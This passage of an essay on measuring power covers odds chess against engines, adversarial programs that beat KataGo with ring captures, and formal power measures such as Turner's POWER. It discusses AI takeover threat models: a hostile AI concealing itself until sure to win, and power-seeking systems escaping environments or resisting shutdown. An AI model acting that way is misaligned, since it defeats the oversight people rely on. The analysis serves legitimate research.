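An experiment with an ordinary engine gave a very different impression. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines, at its highest level on Lichess, with the engine starting with fewer pieces. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, those ratings would give him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

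With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided complications and exchanged pieces whenever he could. At the start, his pieces were worth 39 points and Stockfish's 30, so he had 30 percent more. If each side lost both bishops and both knights, he would have 27 points against 18, which is 50 percent more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to surprise him with. When Stockfish was missing two bishops, he won about half the games. When it was missing a rook, he lost about twenty games before he got a draw, and needed about thirty more to win one. When it was missing a knight, he lost every game.

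An amateur could do this, even though Leela can trouble grandmasters without its queen, mainly because Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. Without a queen, every move is then rated as lost, so Stockfish does not favor moves that an amateur would probably answer badly. It will not make its position slightly worse to set a trap, because its search assumes the amateur will see the trap. Joshi's figures for the ordinary search show the same effect.

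Against Leela, an extra queen is worth much less. By December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a human needed to be close to international master level to break even at queen odds in blitz. The time limit matters too. Kaufman, a grandmaster who was 78 at the time, says he generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz and generally wins when he has longer to think.

Part of Leela's advantage may come from having learned how to play from behind in general, not just from having learned about human mistakes. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, another contributor suggested that Leela plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and would probably do less well against engines. Kaufman disagreed. He thinks the side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He believes the odds programs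 are clearly better than normal engines at odds play even against a traditional engine, though probably by a smaller margin than against humans.

### Intelligence against resources

titotal did the experiment because of an argument about AI. Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that he can beat Stockfish, as long as he has an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have far more resources than it did, such as armies and control over its electricity supply. He also suggests that people might defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

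Stockfish wasn't designed to start with fewer pieces, so the handicap an amateur needs to beat it is only the minimum they might need against a better opponent. Games against the Leela programs have since confirmed this. Still, some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. Some games are also too simple for skill to matter beyond a certain point. For example, anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

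Other objections are about the comparison between chess and the real world. titotal himself accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side, and that chess has none of these. A reader of his essay adds that an AI wouldn't announce itself while it was weak, so people might not learn that there was a conflict until the AI was sure to win. In chess, both players can see that a queen is missing, and the game starts anyway. Chess players also take turns, so a fast player can't make several moves while a slow one is thinking.

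Another reader points to strategy games in which human players reliably beat the computer at the highest difficulty, even though it gets much larger resources. This supports Miles's side, although the result depends on how poorly those programs play.

titotal is right that superior intelligence doesn't make victory certain whatever the resources. But his experiment gives no reason to be confident in any particular advantage. Between 2024 and 2026, the handicap at which strong players struggled in blitz rose from a knight to a queen for a knight, while the rules of chess and the abilities of the humans hardly changed. The developers had mainly found better ways to profit from mistakes that people were already making. Someone who had measured the value of an extra knight in 2024 would have been wrong about it within months.

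### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

Leela at odds is still an excellent chess player, but in the board game Go, researchers have trained a program that beats a superhuman opponent despite being bad at the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

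The program, called an adversary, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and used KataGo's own network to predict replies when it searched for moves. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained again and found a better attack.

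In the new attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Searching more positions makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

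One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the recorded games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. This reversed the usual roles in odds chess, because the program receiving the handicap was normally much stronger than he was.

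KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The change worked against the original adversary but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, and new adversaries defeated all three.

| Defense | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | A new adversary won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, which searched 65,536 positions per move |
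| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | The last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched as much |
| Replacing the type of neural network | Ring attacks also beat the new network |

Search protects the defender, but unevenly. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a fresh adversary that won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page that accompanies the paper, this fell to 4 percent at 4,096 positions. The defenses made some attacks much harder, but the final attacker's 42 percent shows that they didn't remove the weakness. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 would resist such attacks.

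Tseng and colleagues think the remaining likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. A program whose only opponent has the same blind spot may never reach the positions that would reveal it. Human amateurs easily learn to protect a ring of stones, so the adversary's method fails against them.

### Why "usually beats" need not be transitive

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "usually beats" isn't, because the adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats an amateur, and the amateur usually beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors. They also note an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so we might not have expected a cycle involving a player as strong as KataGo.

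No set of ratings can describe these three players correctly, because the adversary would need a higher rating than KataGo, KataGo a higher one than the amateur, and the amateur a higher one than the adversary. So if having more power means usually winning, we have to say against whom, and we can't infer who has more power in one pairing from the results of the other two.

We could avoid the cycle by rating each player on its chance of winning against the opponent it does worst against, since numbers can't form a cycle, but all three ratings would be close to 0. KataGo wins less than 3 percent of its games against the adversary, the amateur has almost no chance against KataGo, and any competent Go player can beat the adversary.

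## Measuring power across many possible goals

A chess or Go player's rating measures success at one goal, winning the game. But when we call a person or a government powerful, we usually mean that it could achieve many different things, whichever of them it wanted. Exchanging two agents' preferences goes a little way towards measuring this, since it considers two goals for each agent. Some AI researchers measure how well an agent could do on average across a much wider range of goals.

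### One agent with many possible goals

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks of power as the average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He is interested in it because AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain power, for example by escaping from a closed environment or resisting a shutdown. He calls his measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

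In the simplest version, an agent chooses one action a, and its goal is a reward function r that gives each action a number. We draw the goal at random from a distribution D. Then

POWER = E over r from D of [max over a of r(a)],

where E means the average. For each goal, we find the best result the agent could get, and then we average these results over all the goals.

Suppose the agent has to choose a room, and its goal gives each room a value between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the rooms' values are independent. An agent locked in one room has a POWER of 1/2. With two rooms to choose from, its POWER is 2/3, and with k rooms it is k/(k + 1). More rooms give more POWER, but each new room adds less than the one before.

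The full definition, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), covers an agent that keeps acting over time. It depends on the agent's current state s and on a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E over R from D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with goal R can collect from s onwards. We subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so the POWER of an agent that picks one of k rooms and stays there is again k/(k + 1). If γ is close to 0, only the nearest rooms matter. If γ is close to 1, an agent does best near the middle of the building, where no room is far away.

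When Turner presented this idea in a talk, a listener called habryka pointed out that the average depends on which goals we include. If most goals were like wanting to be switched off, having many options would hardly help. Turner answered that in a system with finitely many states, we can treat all states alike, for example by drawing their rewards independently from the same distribution. But the result then depends on how we count the states. If we describe one room as two states, its left and right halves, with separate rewards, the POWER of an agent locked inside rises from 1/2 to 2/3. We had the same problem when we counted the issues that Alice and Bob controlled.

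### Several agents

When there are other agents, how well an agent can do also depends on what they do. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* gives the example of someone working on a team project. She will do very well if her teammates do whatever she wants and very badly if they sabotage her, but usually they pursue their own goals.

Turner first thought of defining an agent's power as its ability to get its way even when everyone else does their best to sabotage it. That definition would have come close to measuring what the agent can guarantee. He and Stavrianos instead define power by how well the agent could do against the strategies that the others actually play.

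In their model, each agent i privately learns its goal tᵢ, drawn from a distribution that all the agents know, and then they all act at once. An agent's strategy σᵢ says how likely it is to choose each action for each goal it might have. Let σ₋ᵢ be the strategies of everyone except i, and let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that agent i can expect from the action aᵢ. This expectation averages over the goals the others might have, given what i knows, and over their random choices. Then

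POWER(i, σ) = E over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where σ stands for all the agents' strategies together.

Their theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the agents' rewards always add up to the same number c. It states that

POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ c,

and that the two sides are equal exactly when σ is an equilibrium.

To prove this, let uᵢ be agent i's expected reward from the strategy it actually plays. Its best action can't do worse than this, so POWER(i, σ) is at least uᵢ. The expected rewards u₁ to uₙ add up to c, because the rewards add up to c however the game goes. The POWERs therefore add up to at least c, and any surplus over c is the sum of the differences POWER(i, σ) − uᵢ. Each difference is what agent i could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In an equilibrium no agent can gain this way, so the surplus is zero.

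In the vault game, suppose Ann always wants the vault open and Ben always wants it shut. Whoever gets their way receives 1 and the other receives 0, so c is 1.

| How Ben sets the code | How Ann dials | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fair die | With a fair die | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, the rest equally often | With a fair die | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
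| 1 with probability 0.3, the rest equally often | Always 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Always 1 | Always 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the surplus of 0.2 is what Ann could gain from Ben's mistake by dialing 1. In the third row she does dial 1, which makes her predictable. Ben keeps the vault shut with probability 0.7 but could keep it shut for certain by avoiding 1, so the surplus is 0.3. In the last row the vault never opens, yet Ann has a POWER of 1 because she could open it just by dialing a different digit. Stavrianos gives a similar example of two chess beginners. Only one can win, but both have the power to win, since perfect play would easily beat either.

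Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, arguing that an agent who plays better keeps the same POWER but reduces its opponents'. The agent's own POWER stays the same by definition, but its opponents' POWER doesn't always fall. When Ann starts dialing 1, for example, she triples her chance of success and raises Ben's POWER from 0.9 to 1. Opponents' POWER does fall when playing better means leaving them fewer openings rather than taking advantage of their mistakes.

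Stavrianos also suspects that when agents have identical rewards, their POWERs add up to the same total as they would under perfect cooperation. The vault game is a counterexample. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the vault open but each rolls a die. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and each has a POWER of only 0.1. If they could agree on a digit, each would have a POWER of 1.

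We can again correct for the advantage the rules give to whoever wants the vault shut, this time by tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben wants it open. If both play well, Ann's POWER is the average of her two guarantees, which is half the total we got by swapping their preferences. It is 0.5 if she has to guess the code, 0.75 if a hidden camera shows it to her half the time, and 1 if she always sees it. Ben's POWER is 1 minus Ann's.

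### Is the theorem too obvious?

In the comments on Stavrianos's post, the researcher Adam Shimi called the result underwhelming. He thought it obvious that when one side plays better in a constant-sum game, the others have less chance of getting what they want. He also thought a definition and a single theorem weren't enough to show why the measure was worth having.

Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the agents' POWERs to add up to the same number whatever they did, and didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first formulated it. He was pleased that the result used the same notion of power as his work on single agents. Stavrianos described the theorem as the first step towards a more general account, in which power would be scarcer when the agents' goals had less in common.

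When Shimi reread the proof, he found he had misunderstood the measure. He had thought it described whether a player will win, but it describes how well the player could do if no one else changed strategy. This made him somewhat more positive. The proof is simple, but the theorem was worth stating if both Turner and Shimi could get the sum wrong.

Shimi's other objection is harder to answer. A guarantee depends only on the rules, but to calculate POWER we have to know what the other agents will do, which can be very hard to find out. Looking only at equilibria helps, as Shimi noted, but then we leave out the cases where somebody makes a mistake.

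Another reader found it strange that the agents have more power in total when they all play badly, and suggested using each agent's share of the total. When Ben favors the code 1 and Ann rolls a die, her share would be 0.3/1.2, or 25 percent. Turner thought this would be misleading, because shares always add up to 100 percent while the agents' total power varies. Shares would also make Ann and Ben equal in the last row of the table, although Ann never gets in.

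### Best replies that nobody could find

Turner raised a more serious problem in his talk. Imagine a man who seems to have almost no power because a dozen soldiers are about to shoot him. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there may be a series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. If so, the best plan for nearly any goal starts with those twitches, and the man's POWER is high. A reader of the transcript doubted that such movements exist, and another replied that flashing lights can already cause seizures in people with epilepsy.

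A novice facing a chess master who always plays the same way has a POWER of 1 if the master's strategy contains a losing mistake anywhere. In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the novice who moves first has a POWER of 1, and the expert's is at least 11,339/11,340. Even amateurs had a POWER of about 0.97 or more against the version of KataGo that the adversary beat. POWER therefore has much the same fault as reachability. It is based on the opponent's actual strategy, but it assumes the agent can play any strategy, including one it could never find.

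Turner's favorite solution is to count only what the agent's own way of finding plans would achieve. Let F be that way of finding plans. We give F the agent's history h and a goal g, and it returns a plan F(h, g). The agent's power is then

E over g of [how well F(h, g) does at achieving g].

The man's way of thinking wouldn't produce the right twitches for any goal, so he has little power. The Nim novice picks random moves, so his power to win is 1/11,340.

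This also removes the surplus from the theorem. If each agent's goal is fixed and we count only the plan it would actually choose, its power is its expected reward, and the agents' expected rewards add up to c. When Ben favors the code 1 but Ann hasn't noticed, her power is 0.1 and his is 0.9. In a game that one side wins and the other loses, power is again the probability of getting one's way, as in Weber's definition.

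Ben Pace, who was at the talk, asked how to tell which plans an agent can find. Turner suggested limiting the information that F receives or stopping its search after a set time, but said he had no clean answer yet. A time limit isn't enough by itself, because Leela's results at queen odds depended heavily on its search method even when the number of positions was the same.

What an agent can find may also change, as it did for the researcher who learned the adversary's method against KataGo. Robert Miles asked Turner whether a prisoner who can think of a way out already has the power he would have outside. Under the original measure he does, because the best plan includes the escape. Turner's solution counts a prisoner who can't think of a way out as gaining power when someone opens the door.

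Daniel Filan, another member of the audience, objected that many agents don't take goals as inputs. A program that has learned to play a video game just plays it, and we can't give it a different goal and see what it does. Turner agreed, but thought it was still a useful abstraction to treat people as if they took goals as inputs. He has since added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website, saying it is a misconception to assume that the reward function used to train an AI system describes the system's goals. Any prediction about what a trained system will want depends on that assumption, although the mathematics of POWER does not.

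### What should stay the same when the goal changes?

All these measures depend on how things would turn out if an agent had a different goal. But if Ann's goal changed, Ben might change his strategy too. Multi-agent POWER keeps his strategy fixed. Two other measures keep only his preferences fixed and assume that both agents settle into a new equilibrium.

Görlach and Motz replace one agent's preferences with another's. For two agents, let w(x, y) be the payoff to A, judged by A's real preferences, when A acts on the preferences of x and B acts on those of y. The power of A is

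[w(A, B) − w(B, B)] / [w(A, A) − w(B, B)].

The numerator is the difference A makes by acting on its own preferences instead of B's. The denominator is the difference both agents would make together, so an agent whose preferences alone decide everything has a power of 1. With more than two agents, we average over the other agents whose preferences A could adopt. Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only measure that satisfies five conditions, including that an agent who never affects the outcome has a power of 0.

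In one of Görlach and Motz's examples, two people divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first person gets all of it automatically. Otherwise the second person proposes a division, and if the first refuses, neither gets anything. The second person proposes to keep the whole cake, and the first accepts. The first person can expect 0.9 of the cake, which is also her POWER. But the result would be the same if she wanted the second person to have it all, so Görlach and Motz give her a power of 0. The second person can expect only a tenth of the cake, but the same formula gives him a power of 1 because he decides everything that anyone can decide.

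That seems right for the cake, but the vault is harder. Suppose Ann and Ben would manage to coordinate if they wanted the same thing. When Ann wants the vault open and has to guess the code, the formula gives her 0.1 and Ben 0.9. If they would both roll a die even when they agreed, it gives zero divided by zero. Ben's 0.9 again reflects rules that make the vault likely to stay shut. Görlach and Motz also describe a version that averages over possible preferences. If we average over which of the two wants the vault open, Ann and Ben get equal scores.

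De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, objects that Görlach and Motz leave it to the researcher to decide which preferences are relevant. De Luca's geometric framework instead describes an agent's attitude by how much weight it gives to each agent's payoff, including its own. The weights can be negative, and only their relative size matters, so with two agents we can draw each agent's possible attitudes as a circle. A's power over B is

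One way to measure A's power over B is to divide one difference in B's payoffs by another. The first is B's payoff if A only wants to help B minus B's payoff if A only wants to harm B. The second is B's payoff if everyone wants to help B minus B's payoff if everyone wants to harm B.

In the top line, B keeps its usual preferences. When there are several equilibria, De Luca counts only those for which no other equilibrium is better for everyone.

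In the vault game, Ann is certain to open the vault with Ben's help, but he can also limit her chance to 0.1, so his power over her is 0.9. Ann can raise Ben's chance of keeping it shut only from 0.9 to 1, so her power over him is 0.1. This measure reasonably describes how much they depend on each other's goodwill, but it includes Ben's ability to help Ann, which is irrelevant to a contest.

Both measures can be negative. De Luca gives this game, with A's payoff first:

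| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A plays down | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

A gets more from playing up than from playing down, whatever B does, so B plays left and A gets 1. If A instead wanted to minimize its own payoff, it would play down, so B would play right and A would get 2. A's power over its own payoff is (1 − 2)/(3 − 0) = −1/3. Dan's locked steering wheel helped him in a similar way, by stopping Cora from expecting him to look after himself.

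De Luca also calculates a hierarchy index for a whole game. The index is 0 in symmetric games and 0.61 in a three-player game that one player dominates. It measures how one-sided the relations are, but we have to look at the separate relations to see which players have more power.

### Keeping an agent's limitations fixed

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take a different approach. They want to design AI systems that increase people's power without having to guess what people want, so they need a measure that reflects what real people can do. Their measure of a person's power is

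W = log₂ of the sum over g of V(g)^ζ,

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve the goal g if she had it. This probability takes into account her habits, her errors and her possibly wrong beliefs about what others will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the comparison behind it: the person's behavior changes with each goal, while the AI system's strategy stays the same.

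A person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

In this model, giving a person more options can reduce her power. The parameter β describes how reliably she picks the option she wants. If β is 2, she picks it about 88 percent of the time with two options, 60 percent with six and 28 percent with twenty. If ζ is also 2, her power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. An AI system maximizing her power would therefore offer her about six options.

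An older measure called "empowerment" doesn't have this feature. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next, so anyone with eight buttons that have eight different effects has 3 bits of empowerment. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person with β = 2 would have only about 1.1 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) accordingly describes empowerment as a measure for fully rational agents.

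To apply the formula to Ann and Ben, we take "open" and "shut" as the two goals. If Ann has to guess the code and both roll dice, each has log₂(0.1² + 0.9²), or about −0.29 bits, so they tie. If Ann sees the code and is equally likely to want either result, she has 1 bit and Ben has −1 bit. In both cases, the formula gives the same ranking as the exchange of preferences.

This measure is less convincing when Alice chooses among three places and Bob chooses between two days. If we count each of the six combinations of place and day as a goal and assume that the other person chooses at random, Alice has 0.58 bits and Bob has −0.58. Again, Alice ranks higher only because she has more options.

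Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system designed this way could end up with more power than the people it serves. It might do research and share all its findings, some of which only the system could understand. The measure would show that the people had gained power. To find out who would win a conflict, we would have to calculate the system's power too, and assume that the two sides want opposite things.

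### Which measures can rank two opponents?

| Measure | What stays fixed when an agent's goal changes | Can it rank two opponents? |
|---|---|---|
| POWER for one agent | The environment | No, it has no opponent |
| POWER for several agents | The other agents' strategies | Yes, if both play well and we exchange their goals |
| Turner's solution | The other agents' strategies and the agent's way of finding plans | Yes, including unequally skilled ones, if we know how they find plans |
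| Görlach and Motz | The other agents' preferences | Yes, if both play an equilibrium and we average over opposite preferences |
| De Luca | The other agents' preferences | It ranks them by how much each could help or harm the other |
| Heitzig and Potham | The agent's limitations and the AI system's strategy | Yes, after adapting it to opposite goals and choosing which goals to count |

The chess master and the novice are a harder test than Ann and Ben. Görlach and Motz's measure and De Luca's both assume equilibrium play, so they treat the two players as equally skilled. POWER for several agents gives both a score close to 1 if each plays predictably and makes mistakes. Only Turner's solution and Heitzig and Potham's measure can rank the master higher, because they calculate what the novice could achieve given his limitations.

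They can do this only with a model of how each player chooses moves. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could estimate β by observing people, and we could similarly estimate a chess player's skill from past games. But that estimate would be out of date if the player has improved since.
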